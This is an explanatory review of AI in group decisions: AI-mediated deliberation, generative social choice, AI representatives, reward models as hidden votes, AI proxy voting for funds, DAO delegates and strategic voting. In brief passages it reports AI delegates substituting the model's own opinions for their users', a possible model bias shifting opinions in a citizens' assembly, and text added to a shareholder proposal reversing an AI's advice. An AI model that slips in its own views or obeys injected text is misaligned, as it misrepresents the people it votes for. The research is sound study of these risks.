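The voting rule is the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares options through chains of majorities, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority. It also handles near-identical options well, which matters because a language model can easily write the same compromise several times. Suppose three of five people prefer a compromise and two prefer a hard line. If the model offers three versions of the compromise, each version could get one vote under plurality, and the hard line would win with two. The Schulze method would still elect a version of the compromise, because a majority prefers each version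 to the hard line.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the predicted vote did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The prediction model was small and dated, but it did better than a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings.

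### Tests with human mediators and a citizens' assembly

To compare the machine with people, researchers in the 2024 study made one member of each of 75 six-person groups a mediator. The mediators received training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

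The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. In another test, everyone therefore wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

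People also came to agree more. The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group, which is 60 percentage points when four of five people support a proposal, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar increase when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the increase than the AI does.

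Where people disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. The researchers turned the texts into numbers that represented each text's position, and found that the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, people's views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the researchers found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Good arguments could explain these shifts, but so could a bias in the model, which wrote the statements for every group. The researchers found no significant link between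 the side a statement leaned towards and the direction people moved. This makes it less likely that openly slanted statements caused the shifts, but the test could miss subtler influence, such as a model presenting one side's best argument and the other side's second best.

### Generative social choice

A single statement can make a group look more united than it is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by producing several statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

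Their method asks a language model two kinds of question, or queries:

- The discriminative query asks how highly person i would rate statement α.
- The generative query takes a group of people, S, and a number, r. It asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so each should represent 20. The program sends a generative query with r = 20, which returns the statement that can make some group of 20 people happiest, judged by the least happy person in the group. It then uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like this statement most, removes them, and repeats the process with the other 80.

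If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the condition requires that if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement θ or higher, at least one member of the group is assigned a statement which that member rates θ or higher. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those the model never produced.

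The condition protects groups more than individuals. If 30 of the 100 people share a view, at most 19 of them can end up with a statement that suits them less well than one they could all have supported, because 20 would break the condition. A like-minded group of only 19 people has no guarantee.

The assumption of perfect answers is hard to meet, partly because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can read only 16 of the 100 opinions at a time, no process can guarantee representation, however many queries it makes. But their proof uses an artificial case with a huge number of statements that each appeal to only a few people. If opinions have more structure, for example because they vary along a few dimensions such as religious versus secular, a random sample of people is very likely to be enough, and the sample doesn't have to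 grow with the population.

Fish and colleagues then checked how well GPT-4o answered the queries, using 100 Americans' views on abortion. Each person had rated five statements from 0 to 6, and the model predicted one rating after seeing the other four and the person's written answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

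The generative query was harder. GPT-4o could write a statement for a given set of people but did poorly at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used an ordinary clustering program to find them. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), also identifies this query as the main weakness. In its system, the model writes many candidate statements, and the system keeps the one with the most predicted supporters.

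In the final test, a new sample of 100 people judged the five statements. After the researchers matched each person with one statement, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This goal is easier to meet than the Habermas Machine's because nobody had to accept the other four statements. A government can learn what people think from the statements, but someone still has to choose a policy.

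### Pluralistic agents

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used language models to speak for people as well as to write the group's policy. Each person's agent interviews them and then argues for them in a group of five. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A set of rules can include something for everyone, so conflicts that would be visible in a budget can go unnoticed. The researchers therefore switched to having agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

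They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |p(j) − g(j)|

Here p(j) is the percentage the person wanted for priority j, and g(j) is the percentage in the group's budget. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent each, the absolute differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

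Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Telling agents to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Of the five companies' models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A second experiment with 6,000 deliberations, in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models, confirmed the effects of the instructions and speaking order. The table shows the size of these effects, and its first two rows apply the average effect to the full range of instructions.

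| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 points |
| States the person's preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

These gains are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. A person's own group produced a budget only 6.2 points closer to their wishes than other groups' budgets on the same topic. If the effects are additive, a wordy and stubborn agent gains about as much over a brief and agreeable one as a person gains from being represented. Longer messages may contain better reasons, which would justify some of their influence, but speaking last is no sign of a better argument. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited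 number of turns to use at any point, but have not tested this.

They then had 746 Americans try three procedures in random order. The other four participants in each case were simulated people.

| Procedure | What the person does | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argues with four AI agents | 7.6 out of 10 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gives an interview, then an agent argues for them | 6.9 out of 10 |
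| Single AI | Gives an interview, then one model writes the policy | 6.1 out of 10 |

Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each procedure. On the ratings in the table, where people compared the three procedures directly, agents closed only slightly more than half of the gap. For fairness the figure was 82 per cent, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

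People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they spoke for themselves (15.4 points) than when an agent spoke for them (13.9 points). None of the procedures was a meeting between people, and participants' opinions split evenly when they were asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. The study measured what people thought of the procedures, and its simple budget task can't show which procedure produces better policies.

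### Habermolt

Habermolt applies the same idea on a public website. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *Habermolt* that the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a written memory, and can then join new deliberations without asking the user. Any agent can propose a group statement. All agents rank the proposals, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze method. When a new proposal arrives, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking and counts again. Users can edit anything their agent has written, which also triggers a recount.

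Agents that joined on their own tended to sound alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their opinions within a deliberation averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users with longer profiles did not get more distinctive opinions. This suggests the agents filled gaps in their knowledge with the language model's own views, although the comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the interviewed users may have differed from the others in other ways.

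Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, say the typical problem is that bland statements win because nobody objects to them.

The right to correct an agent helps only if people use it. Habermolt sends users a weekly email about the action that most risks misrepresenting them, but Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them accurately. They think few people will check an agent's work when the result changes nothing. If a council acted on the results, residents would have more reason to check, but uncorrected errors would also do more harm.

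### The drafter's power

Whoever writes the drafts decides what the group can choose. If all 32 statements about the voting age support lowering it, opponents can rank them but can't vote for keeping it at 18. The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates among its candidate statements but had no other mechanism to ensure variety, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up. Human drafters have the same power. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could not choose a compromise between staying in the European Union and making a clean break.

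Omissions are harder to notice than a slanted list. Suppose nine of ten residents complain about speeding and the tenth, who uses a wheelchair, asks for a lower kerb. The model's letter might call for "safer streets for everyone" and win all ten votes without mentioning the kerb. The tenth resident can read the letter and object, but in a group of 1,000, nobody can easily tell whether the model has left out a request or invented one.

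Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a large group into small tables. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each of which agrees on a statement. The system would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and then between the clusters. People could check their own table's statement, but a view held by one person at each table might disappear from all 100 statements, even though 100 residents hold it. Under the guarantee from Fish and colleagues, those 100 people would be just enough to claim one of ten statements. Keeping several statements at each stage might protect minorities better than merging them all into one.

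The drafter can also misjudge what people want. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. This would catch errors before the count, but it is untested and would use some of the time the system is meant to save. The critique round has the best evidence so far. It works because people see the draft while they can still change it, and groups that use a chatbot to write a joint text can run a critique round without special software.

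### Preference training as a hidden vote

The residents' chatbot has usually been through a vote of its own before it drafts anything. To train it, developers show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

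P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is the score. It assumes that everyone shares the same scores and differs only through random variation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when annotators really disagree. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores put the answers in the same order as a Borda count over the annotators.

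If the nine voters from the first example compared every pair of options, B would win 12 of its 18 comparisons, A would win 8 and C would win 7. These win counts equal the options' Borda points, so the reward model would give B the highest score.

The choice of answers to compare can change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer X to answer Y. With only these two answers, X gets the higher score. The developer then adds Z, a version of Y that everyone considers slightly worse. The 60 now rank X > Y > Z, and the other 40 rank Y > Z > X. X still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but Y wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, an average of 70 per cent. Training now favours Y, although the same 60 annotators still prefer X.

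Comparisons also do not record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators have high incomes and find this information a minor nuisance, with a value of −1 point, while it is worth 10 points to the rest. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More data of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons.

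They proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. When the new model compared answers by the low end of their ranges, it did so for 13.4 per cent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. When it didn't use the low end, it preferred the harmful answer for 32.1 per cent, more than the standard model, so the improvement came from acting on the disagreement.

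The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, and the developers wanted the model to respect both. It is less clear what a developer should do when annotators disagree about politics or religion. Avoiding every answer that some group dislikes would let a small group veto answers and could make the chatbot's drafts as bland as Habermolt's winning statements. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should openly treat such choices, from labelling data to setting training goals, as collective decisions. Today, a few people usually make these choices.

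## AI in shareholder votes and DAO votes

A few people also decide most shareholder votes. A share usually carries one vote at the company's annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and vote on executives' pay and other proposals. Few owners attend, so other people vote their shares for them, which is called proxy voting. When people invest through a fund, the fund owns the shares, and its manager usually votes without asking them.

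A large asset manager has to vote on a great many proposals. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) counts 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in one year. The company had 31 stewardship specialists. If they had handled every vote themselves, each would have had to decide about 13 proposals every working day, in addition to meeting companies. They share the work with portfolio managers and analysts.

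### The influence of ISS and Glass Lewis

Fund managers vote so often partly because of how regulators have interpreted their duties. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces the practice to 1988, when the US Department of Labor said that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, solely for the benefit of the plan's members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US fund managers, applied the principle in a 2003 rule. Nearly all managers eventually adopted policies of voting on everything.

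This created a market for proxy advisers, firms that research the proposals, recommend how to vote and can submit their clients' votes. Winston Taylor's *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (2026) estimates that two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90 per cent of the market. Finance professors Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee, writing for the corporate governance institute ECGI, say that roughly a quarter of mutual funds rely entirely on ISS's recommendations when they vote.

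Automatic support from even a minority of shares can decide a vote. Suppose the holders of 25 per cent of a company's shares always follow ISS. A proposal that ISS supports then needs votes from just over a third of the other shares to pass, while one that ISS opposes needs just over two thirds.

ISS's influence on votes is harder to measure, because ISS may recommend what many investors already want. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, mentions research suggesting that a recommendation might shift the result by 20 percentage points. Figures in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* allow a rough check. In 2025, the share of environmental proposals that ISS supported fell from 61 to 15 per cent. If each recommendation shifted the result by 20 points, average support for these proposals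 should have fallen by about nine points. It fell by six, from 21 to 15 per cent. This is compatible with a large influence, but the proposals also changed from one year to the next, and investors may have lost interest for their own reasons.

Critics accuse the advisers of conflicts of interest and political bias. Both firms sell consulting services to companies whose proposals they assess, although they say they keep the two businesses separate. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump accused them of promoting radical political agendas. Shareholder advocacy groups dispute such claims, and ISS describes its research as independent.

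Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, gave his speech a month later. He complained that advisers can influence companies without buying shares. He also admitted that the SEC had contributed to the problem by issuing letters, now withdrawn, that suggested managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes. Daly wanted managers to reconsider their voting policies, though he was not speaking for the Commission. A manager who no longer wants to rely on an adviser can vote less often, hire more researchers or have software do some of the research.

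### Proxy IQ

J.P. Morgan chose to hire more people and build software. In January 2026, it announced an AI tool called Proxy IQ, which would replace outside advisers for votes at US companies from 1 April. Descriptions of the tool differ. RTTNews' *JPMorgan Scraps Proxy Advisers, Shifts U.S. Shareholder Voting To In-house AI* (2026) says that it handles every stage, including the final recommendation. According to The Daily Upside, it supplies data that portfolio managers use to guide their votes. The company's own report describes a similarly limited role, in which the tool assesses filings, collects data and summarises research from more than 3,000 US annual meetings.

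People remain responsible for the decisions. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), a written rule prescribes the vote on some proposals, and staff can override it if they record their reasons. Staff decide other proposals case by case, including those on executive pay and shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues. An administrator determines whether the portfolio managers need to be involved, and a committee can review difficult cases.

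This gives a person authority over the vote, but not necessarily time to study it. If an AI summary omits that a director missed a third of the board's meetings, a portfolio manager who reads only the summary may vote for the director without knowing about the absences. J.P. Morgan could measure this risk by having staff read the full filings for a random sample of shareholder meetings and compare them with the summaries.

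The switch is also less complete than the announcement suggested. The internal memo said the company had eliminated "any reliance on external proxy advisors" for US votes, but the guidelines still allow outside services to decide some votes, for example when J.P. Morgan has a conflict of interest or holds a share only in certain index-tracking portfolios. Outside services also still process the voting instructions. For companies outside the United States, staff may still read outside research, though not the voting recommendations that come with it.

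The bank's asset management business held about $1.3 trillion in equities at the end of 2025, and Proxy IQ covers only those of US companies. Hall writes that the bank has deployed AI voting for $7 trillion in assets, but that figure includes all client assets in the wider division, including bonds and cash, which carry no vote at annual meetings.

J.P. Morgan's published voting totals for 2025 predate the tool, so they can't show its effect. That year, the company opposed management on 10.5 per cent of all proposals and 15 per cent of those about pay. Its staff had already stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations before casting these votes, so the change in April 2026 mainly affected their research and data. Any difference in the 2026 figures therefore won't be because staff stopped following ISS's advice that year.

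How often J.P. Morgan's own teams disagree may be more revealing. The company lets each portfolio team vote its clients' shares as it sees fit, and in 2025 the teams split on 2,198 proposals, 1,769 of them in the Americas. If splits became much rarer after the teams began reading the same AI summaries, the teams could be better informed, or they could all have picked up the same slant. Reading the summaries behind a sample of the votes would help show which.

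Results for the whole market don't isolate the effect of one manager's software either. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that voting at meetings from January to June largely followed established patterns, and that support still differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes a season in which blocs of shareholders fractured, making votes harder to predict. Both can be true, since average support can stay the same while different investors provide it.

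### Training a model on share prices

Proxy IQ is supposed to help a manager apply its own policy. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could instead recommend the votes that most increase a company's value. They used machine-learning methods that find patterns in tables of numbers, and a language model only to sort the proposals into seven topics.

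The method has four steps:

1. Collect information that investors had before each vote, such as the topic, who made the proposal, and the company's profits and debt.
2. Measure how the company's share price moved over the three days around the vote, after allowing for general market movements.
3. Train one set of models on proposals that passed and another on proposals that failed.
4. For a new proposal, predict the price movement in both cases, and recommend the vote that leads to the better one.

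For example, the recommendation is "for" if the models predict a rise of 0.4 per cent when a proposal passes and a fall of 0.3 per cent when it fails.

The data covered US companies from 2007 to 2024, and the test used votes from 2020 onwards. Bakker and colleagues kept only proposals that received between 30 and 70 per cent support. Investors can usually predict a lopsided result, so the share price adjusts before the vote. Close votes also allow a fairer comparison, since a proposal that gets 51 per cent probably resembles one that gets 49 per cent in most other ways.

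When the result matched the model's recommendation, the three-day return was about one percentage point higher on average than when it didn't. The gap was largest, at 1.5 points, for votes within 2.5 points of the threshold. There was no significant gain when results matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendations. Adding ISS's recommendations to the model's inputs didn't improve it, and adding Glass Lewis's made it worse. Companies whose votes matched the model's recommendations also had faster growth in sales and profitability a year later.

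These results are striking, but the model opposed most proposals of every kind. The table shows how often each party supported the proposals in these close votes.

| | Shareholder proposals | Management proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of shareholders | 16% | 87% |
| AI model | 12% | 23% |
| ISS | 91% | 20% |
| Glass Lewis | 69% | 49% |

The model supported fewer shareholder proposals than shareholders or any of the advisers did, and almost as few management proposals as ISS, although Bakker and colleagues describe it as taking a middle position between shareholders and the advisers. Voting against every proposal would have matched the model's votes about four times in five.

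The model nearly always advised "against", so results that matched its advice were mostly rejections. The one-point advantage may therefore partly reflect share prices doing better when close proposals failed, a pattern an investor could act on without any AI. The model would have to beat a rule of opposing every close proposal to show that it can tell good proposals from bad ones.

ISS no longer sells its recommendations to academics and Glass Lewis never has, so Bakker and colleagues used estimates derived from funds' voting records for the comparison with the advisers. Errors in these estimates would make the real advice look less useful than it was.

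The results of close votes matched ISS's advice only 28 per cent of the time, partly because of how close votes are selected. A management proposal that would normally get 90 per cent support may drop to 65 per cent because ISS opposes it. It then enters the sample of close votes but still passes, so it counts as a loss for ISS, even though ISS changed the votes of a quarter of the shares.

A three-day price movement is also a narrow measure of a good decision. It reflects what traders expect, and they may be wrong about changes that take years to have an effect. Some investors accept a lower return in exchange for less pollution or better working conditions. Bakker and colleagues therefore present the model as a benchmark for measuring how much return investors give up for other goals, not as a guide to how everyone should vote.

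### Checking ISS against its own guidelines

The proxy adviser ISS publishes guidelines for its recommendations, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it follows them or favours companies that might buy its consulting services. To check, Souther and Lee had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, apply the guidelines to more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. For each one, the model read the relevant guideline, the sponsor's argument and management's reply, then answered "for" or "against".

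The model agreed with ISS about 74 per cent of the time. A disagreement can mean that ISS departed from its guidelines, that the model misread them, or that the guidelines allowed either answer. The last explanation has become more likely. In 2010, fewer than 15 per cent of the guidelines that applied called for a case-by-case decision, but by 2021 nearly 45 per cent did. The model agreed with ISS more often where the guidelines were explicit.

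The more useful test was whether the model's disagreements with ISS followed a pattern. Some companies hire governance consultants for advice on dealing with proxy advisers. At these companies, the model's output was significantly more likely to be "for", the answer management usually wants, when ISS recommended "against". If the disagreements were random mistakes by the model, they should be about as common at companies without consultants.

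This is reason to suspect bias, but not proof of it. Souther and Lee can't tell whether the consultants worked for ISS or Glass Lewis. A consultant may also have persuaded the company to improve its practices, or given ISS relevant facts that were missing from the two statements the model read. Either would have given ISS good reason to disagree with the model.

They also report for ECGI that the model's recommendations predicted shareholder support and later environmental and social incidents, even after they accounted for ISS's recommendations. These findings need more caution because Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, after all the votes in the sample, so its training data may have included news about what happened at these companies. Testing the model on proposals voted on after its training would rule this out.

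Souther and Lee don't want AI to replace proxy advisers. An AI auditor can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, as long as a person investigates the cases it flags. If the model flagged 100 recommendations and only 20 departed from the guidelines without good reason, a regulator would still have found 20 cases worth pursuing. But a manager who let the same model vote would have cast the other 80 ballots against the policy they were supposed to follow.

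### Hall's copy of ISS

Hall tried to build both a personal delegate and a substitute for ISS. For the delegate, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of his views on how companies should be run and asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Claude recommended voting against the proposal, for the same reasons he would have given. The result was encouraging, but it came from a single proposal that Hall had chosen himself.

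For the second, Hall gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructions based on ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 74 per cent that Souther and Lee found. If the model matched ISS on 32 of 35 proposals, its true rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. Hall also adjusted the instructions while he could see how well the model's answers matched ISS's, so the rate may drop on new proposals.

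An agreement rate also means little without a baseline. In the close votes that Bakker and colleagues studied, ISS supported 91 per cent of shareholder proposals, so a program that always answered "for" would have agreed with ISS 91 per cent of the time. Hall's set included at least one proposal that ISS had opposed, and a different mix of proposals would give a different baseline. A better test would report the model's agreement rate separately for proposals that ISS supported and those it opposed.

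Small changes to the instructions had a noticeable effect. For example, the agreement rate changed depending on whether the instructions emphasised long-term shareholder value or accountability to stakeholders, who also include employees and customers. Hall concludes that replacing an adviser with AI doesn't remove ideology from the process, because someone still has to write the instructions. This is a fair criticism of claims that such a system is neutral, but a manager can at least read its own instructions, test other versions and publish the one it uses.

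Hall also found that text added to a proposal could reverse the AI's advice. He recommends using AI as one adviser among several and says he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised. He discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, and from Meta, which develops AI models and holds shareholder votes.

### AI representatives for fund investors

The AI uses described so far help fund managers or check their advisers, but they don't give investors a say in how the fund votes. Some large managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, now let investors choose from a list of voting policies, such as one based on religious principles or one focused on environmental and social issues. Few people use this option. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2 per cent of eligible investors did. Each policy also covers many issues, so an investor who wants strict climate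 targets but opposes limits on executive pay may find none that fits.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a language model that learns their preferences and predicts how they would vote on each proposal. The fund would then add up the predictions, counting each investor in proportion to the money they have in the fund:

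support = Σ v(i) π(i)

Here v(i) is investor i's share of the fund, and π(i) is the probability that they would support the proposal. The program can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a "yes" or a "no", and this choice can change the result.

| Investor | Share of the fund | Probability of support | Rounded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.3 | No |
| 2 | 30% | 0.9 | Yes |
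| 3 | 10% | 0.9 | Yes |

With the probabilities, support is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 54 per cent, but with rounded votes it is 40 per cent. In a fund with many small investors, rounding is usually the worse choice. If each of 1,000 equal investors has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, about 400 would probably vote for it, but rounding would record no support.

The fund must also decide how to cast its votes based on the total. If it owns a million shares and support is 54 per cent, it could vote 540,000 shares for and 460,000 against, or all one million for. Voting as a block gives the fund more influence over the company, but votes the minority's shares against their wishes. Splitting the vote represents investors more accurately, but leaves a margin of only 80,000 shares. Fulay and colleagues leave this choice to the funds.

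Fulay and colleagues propose a research plan but report no experiment. Researchers could first test the AI's predictions of investors' votes by asking investors how they would vote on past proposals and comparing the answers. Earlier tests of AI delegates in public votes give reason to check the predictions before any fund relies on them. Fulay and colleagues expect long interviews to make the predictions more accurate, but people who won't spend a few minutes choosing a policy are unlikely to sit through an interview.

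The fund could guess these people's views from their age or location, but that would replace a manager's judgement with a stereotype. It would be more honest to let the manager keep voting the shares of anyone who hasn't given instructions. This default would keep the AI's role small at first, although even 2 per cent of a large fund's shares can be more than enough to affect a close vote.

Fulay and colleagues eventually want the AI representatives to predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. The software would then be a trustee instead of a delegate. In an experiment with invented voters, also led by Fulay, trustees often moved towards the model's own opinions.

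As an alternative that doesn't depend on predictions, Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly selected investors, who would discuss the main ethical choices and write guidelines for the fund's manager. Most investors would still have no direct say, but the assembly's members would have time to hear experts and one another. The two ideas could be combined, with an assembly setting the fund's general policy and AI representatives identifying proposals on which many investors seem likely to disagree with that policy.

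### AI delegates in DAOs

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is run by the votes of people who hold its digital tokens. They might decide how to spend pooled money or whether to change shared software. As with shares, a vote's weight usually depends on how many tokens the voter holds. Token holders typically vote directly or choose a delegate, whereas an investor in a fund depends on its manager to vote. In some DAOs, a program carries out the result automatically, so a mistaken vote can move money before anyone intervenes.

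Turnout in DAO votes tends to be low for much the same reason as among small shareholders. There are many proposals to read, and a single holder can rarely change the result. Low turnout gives a lot of power to those who do vote. If a DAO has ten million tokens and the holders of 500,000 vote, someone with 260,000 tokens, or 2.6 per cent of the total, can decide the result alone. If AI delegates voted another 4.5 million tokens, the same person would have only 5.2 per cent of the votes cast.

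AI delegates appeal to DAOs because they could raise turnout, and Free Systems mentions that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building them. However, only a delegate that votes without waiting for approval would raise turnout among people who never open the program. That kind of delegate also most needs testing before it controls a shared fund.

Automatic voting would also undermine the quorum, the minimum turnout that many DAOs require for a proposal to pass. A quorum prevents a few people from making a decision while everyone else is busy. If software votes every time, the DAO will always reach its quorum, even when nobody has read the proposal. A DAO could count all ballots towards the result but only those that a person has confirmed towards the quorum. Routine proposals might then fail for lack of attention, so the DAO could reserve this rule for large payments and changes to its voting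 system.

Many DAOs keep a public record of how each account voted, which helps in testing AI delegates. A developer could train a delegate on an account's first 50 votes and see how well it predicts the next 20. To be useful, the delegate would have to predict votes better than simple rules do, such as always voting "yes" or copying the largest token holder. The test would cover only accounts with a long voting history.

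## Strategic voting, fake voters and other manipulation

An AI delegate that can predict exactly how its owner would vote might still cast a different ballot, because most voting rules sometimes reward strategic voting (the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem). People miss many chances to gain from strategic voting because they rarely know how everyone else will vote and have little reason to calculate when it would help. A program can do that calculation for every voter in every election, and it can also run thousands of accounts, each with its own vote.

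### Computation as a barrier

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if finding a useful false ballot took too much computation. They imagined a voter who knows all the other ballots and is trying to work out whether any ballot they could cast would make a particular option win.

Brandt and colleagues list several rules for which this problem is NP-hard. One is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. Another elects the option with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties in favour of the one that beat stronger opponents.

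But this kind of hardness only matters when there are many options. With five, there are 120 possible rankings, and a program can try them all. Weighted votes, as in a DAO, are a partial exception, because for many voting rules it is NP-hard to work out how a group should coordinate them, even with a few options.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. Many of these problems become easy when preferences are single-peaked, and manipulation was often easy in experiments with other kinds of preferences too. A theorem by Isaksson and colleagues (2010) makes it unlikely that any sensible rule is hard to manipulate in most elections. The theorem applies when all rankings are equally likely and a randomly chosen voter swaps their ballot for a random one. Dictatorships aside, if a rule treats all options alike and always picks a single winner, the chance that the swap helps the voter shrinks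 only polynomially as the election grows. Doubling the number of voters might cut the chance to an eighth, so a program would need eight times as many attempts to find a helpful swap, whereas the search would soon become infeasible if each extra voter halved the chance.

Uncertainty about the other ballots is probably a better barrier to strategic voting than computational difficulty. An organisation can preserve that uncertainty by keeping ballots and running totals secret until voting closes.

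### Manipulating a Borda count

Under Borda, a single voter doesn't need to try every ranking to vote strategically. Suppose four of five voters have already voted. Two ranked the options A > C > B > D, one C > B > A > D and one B > A > C > D. The fifth voter's true ranking is B > A > C > D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other four voters | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Total with the honest ballot, B > A > C > D | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
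| Total with A moved to last place, B > C > D > A | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total with B > D > C > A | 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

An honest ballot elects A. Moving A to last place isn't enough, because C then ties with B. A greedy method finds the ballot in the bottom row by putting B first, then filling each remaining place with an option that would still score below B there. In second place, A would reach 11 points and C would reach 10, so only D fits. In third place, A would reach 10, so C goes there and A comes last.

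Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that this method finds a successful Borda ballot for a single voter whenever one exists. The problem becomes NP-hard when several voters have to coordinate their false ballots.

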